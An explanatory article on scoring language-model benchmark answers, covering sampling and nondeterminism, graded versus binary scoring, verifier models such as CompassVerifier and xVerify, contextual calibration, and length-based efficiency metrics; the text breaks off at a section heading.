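# Graded scoring of language-model answers and the use of verifier models as judges

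## How are language-model answers usually scored, and what is a graded score?

Graded scoring marks a language model's answers on a scale with several quality levels, whereas most benchmarks use only two, right and wrong. A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, usually exam questions or practical tasks, that researchers use to compare models. The scoring method matters because, as Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k*, benchmark results shape which models people adopt, what counts as progress and where money goes.

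A completion is the full text a model produces in reply to one prompt, including any reasoning it writes before the answer. A completion for a math contest problem can contain tens of thousands of words of attempts and checks, and ordinary scoring reduces all of it to a 1 or a 0.

### Tokens, sampling and repeated trials

A language model handles text in small units, or tokens: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a digit, a punctuation mark. It writes a completion one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If ℓ(i) is the logit of token i, then

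p(i) = exp ℓ(i) / Σⱼ exp ℓ(j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set for the next position. This drawing is sampling. It goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end, or until the text reaches a length limit that the evaluator has set. In the formal account that Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) give in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, the probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at the moment of drawing.

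Evaluators can make token sampling more or less random with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the formula converts the logits to probabilities. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes them to about 0.91 and 0.09. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

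An evaluator who asks a model the same question twice draws two samples from one distribution, and a different token early in the reasoning can lead to a different final answer. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from an AI company, traces this remaining variation to computer arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds. The server's load can therefore change the last digits of the logits.

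Rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and change a model's accuracy, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but considerable for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model could easily have chosen a different token.

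When a model's answers are sampled, the benchmark score from a single run is one outcome of a random process. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for this instability, notes that the same set-up can produce different reasoning, answers and costs from run to run. The usual remedy is to ask each question several times, and each completion is called a trial. For *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri and colleagues ran 80 trials per question with 20 models on four mathematics contests of 30 problems each, for a total of 192,000 completions. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens per completion.

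### Marking a mathematics benchmark

Contest problems are easy to mark automatically because each has one short answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the four contests, has two sets of 15 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number. The prompt typically asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematical documents. A program then extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the reference answer, which is known to be right. The program records a binary score, 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer.

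Extraction can itself cause scoring errors. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a rule that searches a completion for a given pattern. In the example in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, the rule extracts 42 from "The answer is 42". If it finds no match, it marks the completion incorrect, so a model that solved the problem but did not follow the requested format gets the same 0 as a model that could not solve it.

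The marks go into a table with one row for each question and one column for each trial. Here is a small invented one:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Average accuracy is the mean of all the entries in the table, here 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Pass@k, the other common summary, is the probability that at least one of k completions to a question is correct, averaged over the questions. Pass@2 is 0.78 for this table.

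### From two values to several

In *Don't Pass@k*, an entry in the table can be any whole number from 0 to some maximum C, not just 0 or 1, and each number stands for a category of completions of similar quality. A scheme consists of a rule that assigns completions to categories and a utility weight for each category, which is how much the evaluator values a completion of that kind. The graded score is the mean of the entries after each is replaced by its category's weight. Average accuracy is the special case with two categories and the weights 0 and 1.

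A graded score gives partial credit, as teachers often do. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) sorts solutions to programming exercises into five levels, from "Mastery" down to "Non-gradable", and converts each level into a university grade. A model with 80% of its solutions at Mastery (8.45 points), 10% at Proficient (6.95) and 10% at Developing (5.45) gets 8.0, an A-minus. Inspect has a simpler scale. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, its built-in grades are correct, partial, incorrect and no answer, which count by default as 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.

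What a binary score leaves out is easiest to see in a single row. Suppose that the four trials of Question 1 in the table went as follows:

- In trial 1 the model boxed the right answer after 2,000 tokens.
- In trial 2 it boxed the right answer after 30,000 tokens of false starts and repeated checks.
- In trial 3 it boxed a wrong number after 9,000 tokens.
- In trial 4 it was still calculating when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and gave no answer at all.

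The binary scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, but someone who pays by the token pays fifteen times as much for the answer in trial 2 as for the same answer in trial 1. The wrong boxed number in trial 3 may mislead a reader who trusts it, whereas the missing answer in trial 4 at least shows that something has failed. Trial 4 was also truncated, meaning that the completion was cut off at the token limit, so we can't tell whether the model would have reached the correct answer with more tokens.

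Hariri and colleagues define twelve schemes that draw such distinctions. They use the correctness of the answer, its formatting, the length of the completion, the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, and the output of a verifier model, a second model that estimates how likely the completion is to be correct, wrong or off-task. Two of the schemes, applied to the four trials, give these categories (on the assumption that 2,000, 9,000 and 30,000 tokens fall in the shortest, middle and longest third of completions for the benchmark):

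| Completion | Binary score | "Format Aware" category | "Efficiency-Adjusted" category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Right, very long | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong, boxed, medium length | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut off, no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Format Aware scores answers on correctness and whether they include a box, so it puts both right answers in one category. Efficiency-Adjusted also takes length into account and separates all four. More categories give the evaluator more information only if they separate answers by differences the evaluator cares about.

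The numbers in the last column are labels, not scores. The long right answer is labelled 6 and the short one 4, even though the scheme is meant to reward short, correct completions. An evaluator ranks the answers only by assigning a weight to each label. For example, an evaluator might give the short right answer 1, the long one 0.7, the missing answer 0.1 and the wrong one 0. The row would then average 0.45, compared with 0.50 under binary scoring. An evaluator with an unlimited budget would choose different weights and get a different average from the same four completions.

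Many evaluations sort answers into several grades but don't keep those distinctions in the final score. *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on data in tables, labels every answer as correct, partial or incorrect, but its accuracy figure counts only the correct ones, and runs that reached a token limit are counted as incorrect. Inspect has separate labels for a wrong answer and for no answer, but both count as 0. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that, by default, averaging over repeated runs removes the difference before any statistics reach the evaluator. Reporting how often each category occurs preserves the difference without requiring a choice of weights, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a function for this.

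### Rule, human or judge

A grade can come from a fixed rule, a human or another language model, which is then called a judge. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the three in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Rules are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid answers that nobody foresaw. The guide gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had to book a flight in a simulated customer-service test. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the test marked it as a failure.

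Evaluators check the other two methods against human grading, but human grading takes time and money, which often determ which method a study uses. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) calls grading by qualified humans ideal but uses OpenAI's GPT-4o because of a limited budget. The judge receives the problem, a correct solution and the solution under test, which it scores from 0 to 100 for correctness and completeness. Because the judge samples its tokens, its scores can vary, so the study averages three scores for each solution. The three seldom differed much, which the study takes as a sign of reliability. That evidence is weak on its own, because a judge with a constant bias would also give consistent scores. The study also compares the judge's scores with human scores, which is a better test.

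The choice of grader is separate from the number of possible grades. *EvaLearn* (2025) uses a judge that gives only 0 or 1, and an answer that misses even one requirement gets 0. The judge in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and is instructed to count a random guess as an attempt. *SleuthBench* uses a rule to check plain numerical answers, with a tolerance of 5%, and a judge to grade the rest. A verifier model is a judge with the narrow task of assessing whether a completion is correct, usually with access to the reference answer.

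A judge can also fail to produce a usable verdict, and evaluators have to decide how to treat that question in the average. UK AISI counts an unreadable answer from the tested model as incorrect, but excludes the question if the judge's verdict is unreadable. In a run of four questions with one right answer, one wrong answer, one software error and one unreadable verdict, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, calculated from only the two scored questions.

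The methods above grade one completion at a time. A judge or a human can instead read two completions to the same prompt and choose the better one. This suits open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, where no reference answer exists. Hariri, Chen and colleagues warn that the wording of the judge's prompt and the order of the two texts can change the scores here, so evaluators need to report both. A comparison also shows only which completion is better, not how good either one is, so a judge can prefer one of two proofs when both are wrong. Graded scoring, as the term is used here, requires a grade for each completion on its own, and the results table is built from those grades.

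Whether graded scoring is worth the extra effort depends on how much it adds to average accuracy and how much error a model introduces when it does the grading. A scheme with seven categories might rank models the same way average accuracy does, and every mistake the judge makes affects the score as if the tested model had made it.

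## How does a verifier model turn an answer into class probabilities?

A verifier model computes a score for each label it could give, such as correct, wrong or invalid, and a formula turns these scores into class probabilities. A fixed rule takes less compute, but the argument for using a verifier instead is that rules misgrade some completions.

### Where fixed rules fail

One test problem for verifiers asks for the value of f(g(f(g(f(8))))), where f takes the square root and g squares. The reference answer is 2√2, and one model's completion ends with √8. These are the same number, but a program that compares characters marks the completion wrong. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives simpler cases: "alpha" and α, 1000 and 10³, "one hundred" and 100. Some tools can convert mathematical notation, but they need error-free typesetting code.

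Long reasoning makes the answer harder to find, because a completion may contain intermediate results, a first answer, a correction and a second answer. A rule has to pick out the final answer from clues such as the words "The answer is".

Chen and colleagues tested six rule-based tools on 6,122 completions labelled by GPT-4o and human annotators. OpenCompass could handle only multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and it matched the labels on 80% of them. LM Eval Harness handled all four question types in the test and matched 48% of the labels. Math-Verify, a tool for mathematical expressions, matched 87% on mathematics but only 30% on classification, where the model has to name the sentiment of a review, for example. The researchers had rewritten some answers into unusual formats, so the set is harder for rules than an ordinary benchmark. Rules work best when every answer has one narrow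 form, like the whole-number answers of the AIME.

### CompassVerifier's labels and training

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of verifier models for many kinds of answers. The team trained versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), starting from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hariri and colleagues use the smallest version in their schemes.

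The verifier receives a single prompt that opens with grading instructions. It must treat the reference answer as correct, compare only the completion's final answer with it, and accept equivalent expressions. If a question has several parts, all of them must match. The question, the reference answer and the completion follow the instructions, and the verifier must reply with A for correct, B for wrong or C for invalid. It must also ignore mistakes in the reasoning, so a completion that reaches the right number by a faulty argument should get an A.

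The invalid label, C, covers completions that break off, repeat themselves endlessly, consist mostly of garbled text or refuse to answer. Liu and colleagues also use it when the question or the reference answer is damaged, although the prompt tells the verifier never to doubt either. A high probability of C can therefore reflect a fault in the benchmark rather than the tested model. Hariri and colleagues call this label "off-task", a term that covers only some of the cases in the training data.

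Many borderline verdicts depend on conventions. An unsimplified formula is correct unless the question asks for the simplest form. A model that corrects a wrong first answer gets an A, and one that abandons a right answer gets a B. A number with more decimal places than the reference answer is wrong if it doesn't round to the reference. A human grader might reasonably decide some of these cases differently, and an evaluator who uses the verifier adopts its conventions.

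To collect examples, Liu and colleagues gathered more than 1.3 million completions from 53 models, on questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. They then filtered them in three stages:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged each completion without writing any reasoning. If all three agreed, the researchers discarded the completion as too easy.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the rest under several prompts, this time with written reasoning. If its verdicts agreed, the completion went into the training pool.
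3. Human annotators labelled about 5,000 of the completions still in dispute, after the researchers had removed duplicates, proofs and open-ended questions.

Further filtering left 2,817 completions, which form the test set VerifierBench. Of these, 1,092 are correct, 1,526 are wrong and 199 are invalid. Most of the disputed completions were wrong, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that language models tend to accept wrong answers.

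The labels in the training pool come from agreement among DeepSeek-V3's own verdicts, so any mistake it makes under every prompt enters the training data. To counter this, experts checked 5,000 examples and recorded why labels were wrong. The researchers sorted the reasons into more than 20 types of error and had DeepSeek-V3 write 24,294 new examples of them. They also added 18,118 examples with rewritten formulas. DeepSeek-V3 produced up to three equivalent forms of a reference answer, and an algebra program checked that they were equal. Together with 54,420 examples from the pool, these made a training set of 96,832.

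The researchers also reworded the grading prompt in many ways and cut pieces out of long reasoning so the verifier would not depend on one format. Together, the error examples and the rewritten formulas raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 87.5%.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

The table gives the percentage of VerifierBench completions that each model labeled correctly, choosing from three labels. The average weights the four domains equally.

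| Model | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-3B | 73.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 77.7 | 88.1 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 82.0 | 90.0 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
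| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 46.1 |

Accuracy rises with size in the CompassVerifier family, and even the 3-billion-parameter version is more accurate than the much larger general models. Mathematics is the hardest domain for every model in the table. General models do worst on long sequences and formulas, since the verifier has to compare a sequence element by element.

The way Liu and colleagues selected the completions explains part of these gaps. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the three models in the first stage, and only completions on which the three disagreed could reach the test set, so each one was misjudged by at least one of them. A program that always answered "wrong" would be right on 54% of VerifierBench, more than Qwen2.5-7B is. The second stage put DeepSeek-V3 at a similar disadvantage.

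For the same reason, CompassVerifier-3B's score of 73.4% in mathematics can't be used to estimate how often it errs on an ordinary contest, where most completions are easy to judge. VerifierBench contains only three completions from AIME 2024.

CompassVerifier also has an advantage on the test because its training data came from the same process. On the hard part of VerifyBench, a test set from another group, the 3-billion-parameter version still scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 (87.4% vs. 81.8%).

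Accuracy hardly reflects how well a model handles the invalid label, because only 7% of the completions have it. Macro-F1 is a better measure here because it gives all labels equal weight. For each label, it combines the share of the model's verdicts with that label that are right and the share of true cases the model finds. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 tie on accuracy but score 67.8 and 60.9 on macro-F1, while CompassVerifier-3B scores 80.6. According to Liu and colleagues, general models often overlook repetition and truncation.

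Chen and colleagues' verifier, xVerify, has only two labels, correct and wrong. They trained 14 versions with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On their own test set, the smallest version agreed with the test set's labels on 96.9% of completions, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o judging without written reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested xVerify on VerifierBench, counting invalid completions as wrong so that they could include two-label verifiers. The smallest version scored 79.8%, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.8% overall and 64.3% in mathematics. Much of the drop is probably because VerifierBench keeps only disputed completions.

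With two labels, a truncated completion has to count as either correct or wrong. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to judge an overlong completion by its final answer, and to mark it wrong if it kept changing its answer without settling on one. If the text broke off during a last check, the annotators were to judge any clear answer it had already given, and mark it wrong if there was none.

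Suppose a model states the right answer after 20,000 tokens but reaches the token limit while still checking it. The completion is correct under xVerify's rules, but CompassVerifier's prompt classifies an answer that breaks off midway as invalid. The fourth trial in the earlier example, which ended with no answer, would be incorrect under xVerify's rules and invalid under CompassVerifier's.

These comparisons show that a small model with suitable training could outperform large general models from 2024 and 2025 at this task. Much stronger general models have come out since, so the ranking may be different now.

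### Reading probabilities from next-token scores

To get class probabilities, the evaluator takes the verifier's logits for the tokens A, B and C at the position where the answer belongs, ignores all others, and applies softmax, the same formula that gives token probabilities. Suppose the logits are 2 for correct, 1 for wrong and −1 for invalid. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (the sum exceeds 1 only through rounding). The calculation needs one pass through the model and no sampling, so the result doesn't vary randomly as a sampled verdict can.

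These raw probabilities are often hard to use. Hariri and colleagues mention saturation, where nearly every completion gets a probability close to 0 or 1, so the probabilities add little to the verdict. They also note that an answer's format, as well as its content, can affect the verifier's confidence.

Long completions may also be a problem. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. Completions in *Don't Pass@k* can be that long on their own, and the verifier's prompt adds the instructions, the question and the reference answer, so the longest inputs are probably longer than any used in training.

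### When the label is not the next token

The three probabilities add up to 1 even if the model was about to write something other than a label. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.006, B with 0.003 and C with 0.001, and some other token with the remaining 0.99. After conversion, the evaluator sees 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as if the labels had held all of the probability.

In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) tested four models that judge whether a statement agrees with a video. The models chose between two statements, A and B, and the researchers first read the probabilities at the first token after the prompt. For GLM-4.5V, the two letters together held less than 1% of the probability there in every test condition, because the model puts its answer inside its own answer box and the letter comes later in the output. For InternVL3.5-38B, the letters held practically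 100% on natural videos but 5% to 33% on an artificial tracking task.

Weng and Huang found the right position by having each model write short answers to a sample of questions and noting where it put the letter. They did not look at the correct answers, so they could not favour a position that happened to raise accuracy. They also added the probabilities of each letter with and without a space before it, because these are separate tokens. At the new position, GLM-4.5V assigned about 94% to 95% of the probability to the two letters on natural videos.

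Changing the position raised GLM-4.5V's accuracy only from 61.1% to 63.3% on one kind of comparison and from 56.1% to 59.0% on another, so the tiny share of probability on the labels at the old position had already carried most of the information. A large share does not guarantee the best accuracy either. A third model, Molmo2-8B, already put over 99.9% of the probability on the letters at the first position, yet its accuracy on one kind of comparison rose from 30.5% to 37.5% when the researchers added the word "Answer:" and read the next token. Weng and Huang recommend publishing the labels' share of the probability alongside the scores.

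CompassVerifier's prompt shows how the problem could arise with text. Its first instruction is to return only the letter A, B or C, but a later one is to reply with the word CORRECT, INCORRECT or INVALID. A model that follows the second instruction does not begin its reply with A when it judges an answer correct. If its vocabulary splits CORRECT after the first letter, part of the probability for "correct" is counted under C, the label for invalid. Training on single letters should prevent this in CompassVerifier itself, but an evaluator who gives the same prompt to a general model needs to check for it.

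### Contextual calibration

A verifier can also favour one label regardless of what the completion contains. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found this bias in GPT-3. They gave it a few labelled film reviews, then a review consisting only of "N/A". An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between "Positive" and "Negative", but GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive".

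The researchers traced such leanings to three causes: labels that occur often in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in the model's training text. On a test with equal numbers of items in 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". A verifier prompt without worked examples avoids the first two causes, but the third could still affect its labels.

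Zhao and colleagues correct for this bias with contextual calibration, which divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input. Suppose a new review gets 0.60 for Positive and 0.40 for Negative. Dividing by the content-free probabilities, 0.618 and 0.382, gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the verdict changes to Negative. The researchers averaged the content-free probabilities over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it depend less on the choice of prompt.

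Zhao and colleagues worked with probabilities because OpenAI's interface did not provide logits. Hariri and colleagues have the logits of CompassVerifier-3B, and use the formula

p(y | x) = softmax((s(y) − b(y)) / T),

where x is the whole prompt, s(y) is the logit of label y for that prompt, b(y) is its logit on a content-free input, T is a temperature, and softmax is the usual name for the conversion from logits to probabilities. Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, since exp s / exp b = exp(s − b). At T = 1 the formula therefore gives Zhao and colleagues' quotients, rescaled so that they add up to 1.

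Take the earlier logits of 2, 1 and −1, and suppose that the content-free input gives 1, −0.5 and −1:

| | Correct | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit s(y) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability before correction | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Baseline b(y) | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Difference s(y) − b(y) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Probability after correction (T = 1) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The verdict flips from correct to wrong because the completion moved the scores towards "wrong". The verifier scored "correct" 1.5 points above "wrong" without any content, but only 1 point above it with the actual completion.

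The temperature cannot change which class is most probable, because it divides all the differences by the same number. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.35, 0.44 and 0.21, which are closer together but in the same order. A temperature above 1 can reduce saturation.

Neither step alone makes the probabilities statistically accurate, which would mean, for example, that 80% of the completions given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Zhao and colleagues note that their method has a different aim. To get statistical accuracy, an evaluator would have to choose T using completions whose correctness is known.

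Contextual calibration assumes that a model should give every class equal probability when the input has no content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows that this assumption can fail when the task is to compare two texts. When a model has to judge whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" pushes it towards "yes", apparently because the two texts match. Using random words instead of "N/A" also failed on this task.

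A verifier also compares the completion with the reference answer. If "N/A" replaces both, they match, and "correct" is a sensible verdict. A high baseline for "correct" is then not a sign of bias, and subtracting it penalises correct answers. If the completion is left empty instead, the verifier is instructed to answer "invalid", so subtracting that baseline makes truly invalid completions look better than they are. The flipped verdict in the table could fix a mistake or introduce one, depending on where the baseline of 1 for "correct" came from.

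An evaluator could instead estimate the verifier's leaning from its average logits over many real completions. But a strong model's answers are mostly correct, so subtracting this average would remove part of the difference between strong and weak models that the benchmark is meant to measure. The safest check is to compare the verdicts before and after the correction with human labels on similar questions.

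### Expected grades on a numeric scale

If a judge gives a grade from 1 to 5 rather than a label, the same reading of token probabilities yields a finer score. G-Eval, a method that researchers at Microsoft published in 2023, multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results:

expected grade = Σₛ s · p(s).

Suppose a judge assigns one summary probabilities of 0.1 for grade 2, 0.6 for grade 3 and 0.3 for grade 4, and assigns another summary 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same grades. The most likely grade is 3 in both cases, but the expected grades are 3.2 and 2.8. Using the expected grade was meant to break such ties, which are frequent because judges tend to give the same few grades. GPT-4's interface did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the researchers had GPT-4 grade each text 20 times and used the frequency of each grade to estimate its probability.

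Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean grade under a judge's probabilities with the most likely grade, and found that the mean agreed better with the known preferences. The mean still discards information, because a judge that puts all its probability on grade 3 has the same mean as one that splits it evenly between grades 1 and 5, though the second case may deserve human review. The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

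Computing an expected grade from a verifier's labels requires assigning each label a utility weight. If "correct" has a weight of 1 and the other two labels have a weight of 0, the expected grade equals the probability of "correct".

### Reasoning before the verdict

Having a judge write out its reasoning before its verdict changes both how often it is right and what its probabilities mean. Weng and Huang measured the effect on accuracy. In some of their tests, a model watches a video of an object moving among three cups and chooses between two descriptions of the object's path. Both descriptions begin and end in the same places, and a second video makes the other description true. A model that guesses gets both videos right 25% of the time. Without written reasoning, three of the four models got both right only 5% to 9% of the time, because they usually gave the same answer to both videos.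 With written reasoning, those three got both right 70% to 100% of the time.

The gain depended on the text the models wrote. Weng and Huang cut off the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, at different points and read its answer there. It got both videos right in 19% of cases after 64 tokens, 78% after 256 and 99% after 1,024. When the researchers supplied the object's position after every move as text, all four models were right every time, even without reasoning. The models could compare two sequences in one step, but they needed written steps to work out each sequence.

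Reasoning brought no significant gain on natural videos, where a model first has to find the event in question. When one of the two statements denied that the event had happened, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B by about 23 percentage points each. Qwen3-VL-32B often missed the event and then reasoned that the denial was correct.

Matching an answer to a reference answer usually takes few steps, and written reasoning helps little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 96.4% to 97.0% on one set and lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on another. On the first set, grading costs rose from $13.09 to $20.15. Reasoning may help more with long sequences and complicated formulas, which take many steps to compare.

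Reasoning also narrows the spread of the probabilities. Once the judge has written that the answer matches the reference, the letter A is almost certain to follow. Its probability then measures how well the letter fits the text before it and no longer reflects doubt about whether the reasoning was right. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrowing often made judges worse when they used the whole distribution.

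Suppose a judge model reasons about the same completion ten times. After seven of the reasoning texts, it assigns "correct" a probability of 0.99, and after the other three, 0.01. Each run looks nearly certain, but the average probability of "correct" is about 0.70. Computing this average takes ten long outputs, whereas reading the logits directly, without reasoning first, takes a single pass.

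## What do length, truncation and token likelihood reveal about an answer?

A verifier model needs an extra pass over every completion, but the software that runs the tested model already records each completion's length in tokens, why it ended and, with the right settings, the probability the model assigned to each token. Hariri and colleagues log this information for every trial. It describes how the model produced the text, so it is only indirectly linked to the quality of the answer.

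### Length and overthinking

Hariri and colleagues express a completion's length as its token ratio, which is its token count divided by their limit of 32,768 tokens. The four trials of Question 1 in the earlier example have ratios of 0.06, 0.92, 0.27 and 1. The ratio ranks completions in the same order as the token count and also shows how close each one came to the limit.

Evaluators measure length mainly to detect overthinking, where a model uses more tokens without becoming more reliable. Long reasoning may contain necessary steps and corrections, but also hesitation, restatement and needless doubt about a right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on a set of puzzles called CogniLoad. In each puzzle, the model reads a description of several people and a list of up to 250 changes to their clothes, location and so on, then answers a question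 about one person's final state. Among the completions that finished, wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones. GPT-5 averaged 11,856 tokens for a wrong answer and 6,370 for a right one. Only two of the 25 models wrote shorter wrong answers than right ones.

A long completion is therefore a mild warning sign, but length may not be what causes the errors. Hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Comparing several trials of the same question would remove this effect by holding difficulty constant.

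Kaiser and colleagues also estimated how much text the models wrote after reaching the answer. For each correct completion, they found the earliest point at which the extraction program would have returned the right answer, then recalculated the number of correct answers per token as if the model had stopped there. On CogniLoad, this rate rose by 30% for the median model and by 169% for the wordiest. On GSM8K (arithmetic problems), ProofWriter (logical proofs) and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles), the median gain was below 1%. These are upper limits, since a model has no access to the reference answer and so can't reliably stop as soon as it matches it. The right answer may also first appear as a guess that the later text confirms.

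The appropriate length of an answer depends on the task. Kaiser and colleagues divide the token count by a measure of the work that a question requires, such as the number of steps in the reference solution to an arithmetic problem. On CogniLoad, the average ranged from 13.7 tokens per unit of work for one model to 127.0 for another. The token ratio doesn't adjust for the work required, so a necessary 20,000-token case analysis looks as wasteful as 20,000 tokens spent on a simple sum.

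### Correct answers per thousand tokens

Kaiser and colleagues measure efficiency as the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. They divide total correct answers by total tokens. Averaging a ratio for each question would give too much weight to lucky guesses, because a correct answer in 100 tokens would count a hundred times as much as one in 10,000.

They then split efficiency into three parts:

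E = 1000 · r_ctx · r_logic / E[T]

Here r_ctx is the share of completions that finish within the token limit, r_logic is the share of finished completions that are correct, and E[T] is the mean number of tokens, including those in truncated completions. The formula counts every truncated completion as a failure. These are the results for six of the models on CogniLoad:

| Model | Accuracy | Finished (r_ctx) | Correct if finished (r_logic) | Mean tokens | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
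|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89% | 98% | 91% | 5,869 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 98% | 95% | 6,897 | 0.134 |
| o4-mini | 76% | 98% | 78% | 6,232 | 0.123 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 48% | 100% | 48% | 3,980 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 77% | 97% | 14,416 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19% | 94% | 20% | 14,690 | 0.013 |

For o4-mini, the calculation is 1000 × 0.98 × 0.78 / 6,232 = 0.123. Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost as accurate but less than half as efficient, and the formula shows where the difference comes from. o4-mini finishes 1.27 times as often and its finished answers are correct 0.80 times as often, while Gemini uses 2.31 times as many tokens. Multiplying these three factors gives o4-mini's overall advantage of about 2.4. Kaiser and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum.

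The three parts are not independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's finished completions averaged about 11,900 tokens, but its truncated ones were longer and raised the overall mean to 14,416. The truncated completions therefore made the model look wordier as well as less likely to finish. Its 97% also covers only the puzzles it finished, which were probably the easier ones, while o4-mini's 78% covers nearly all the puzzles.

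This overlap makes it harder to tell what limits a model. Kaiser and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as limited mainly by truncation. But in their comparison with o3, its lower completion rate multiplies its efficiency by 0.79, while its higher token use per unit of work multiplies it by 0.38. Length therefore accounts for more of the gap, although truncated completions contribute to that length. The limitation is easier to identify for models such as GLM-Z1-32B, which always finish and write little but are often wrong.

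Efficiency can't replace accuracy as a measure of a model. GLM-Z1-32B is nearly as efficient as o4-mini because its completions are short, but it solves 48% of the puzzles, compared with 76% for o4-mini. Across all 25 models, the rankings by accuracy and by efficiency had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means identical rankings.

A model's efficiency may be more stable across benchmarks than its accuracy. Kaiser and colleagues ranked 14 models by each measure on all four benchmarks and compared the rankings between each pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy. The uncertainty is large with only 14 models, and the accuracy ranking was more stable than the efficiency ranking between GSM8K and ZebraLogic.

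Token counts are also an imperfect measure of the resources used to produce an answer. When the researchers replaced tokens with elapsed time on GSM8K, the new efficiency ranking correlated only 0.27 with the old one. An evaluator who cares about waiting time or electricity should measure those directly.

### Truncation and repetition

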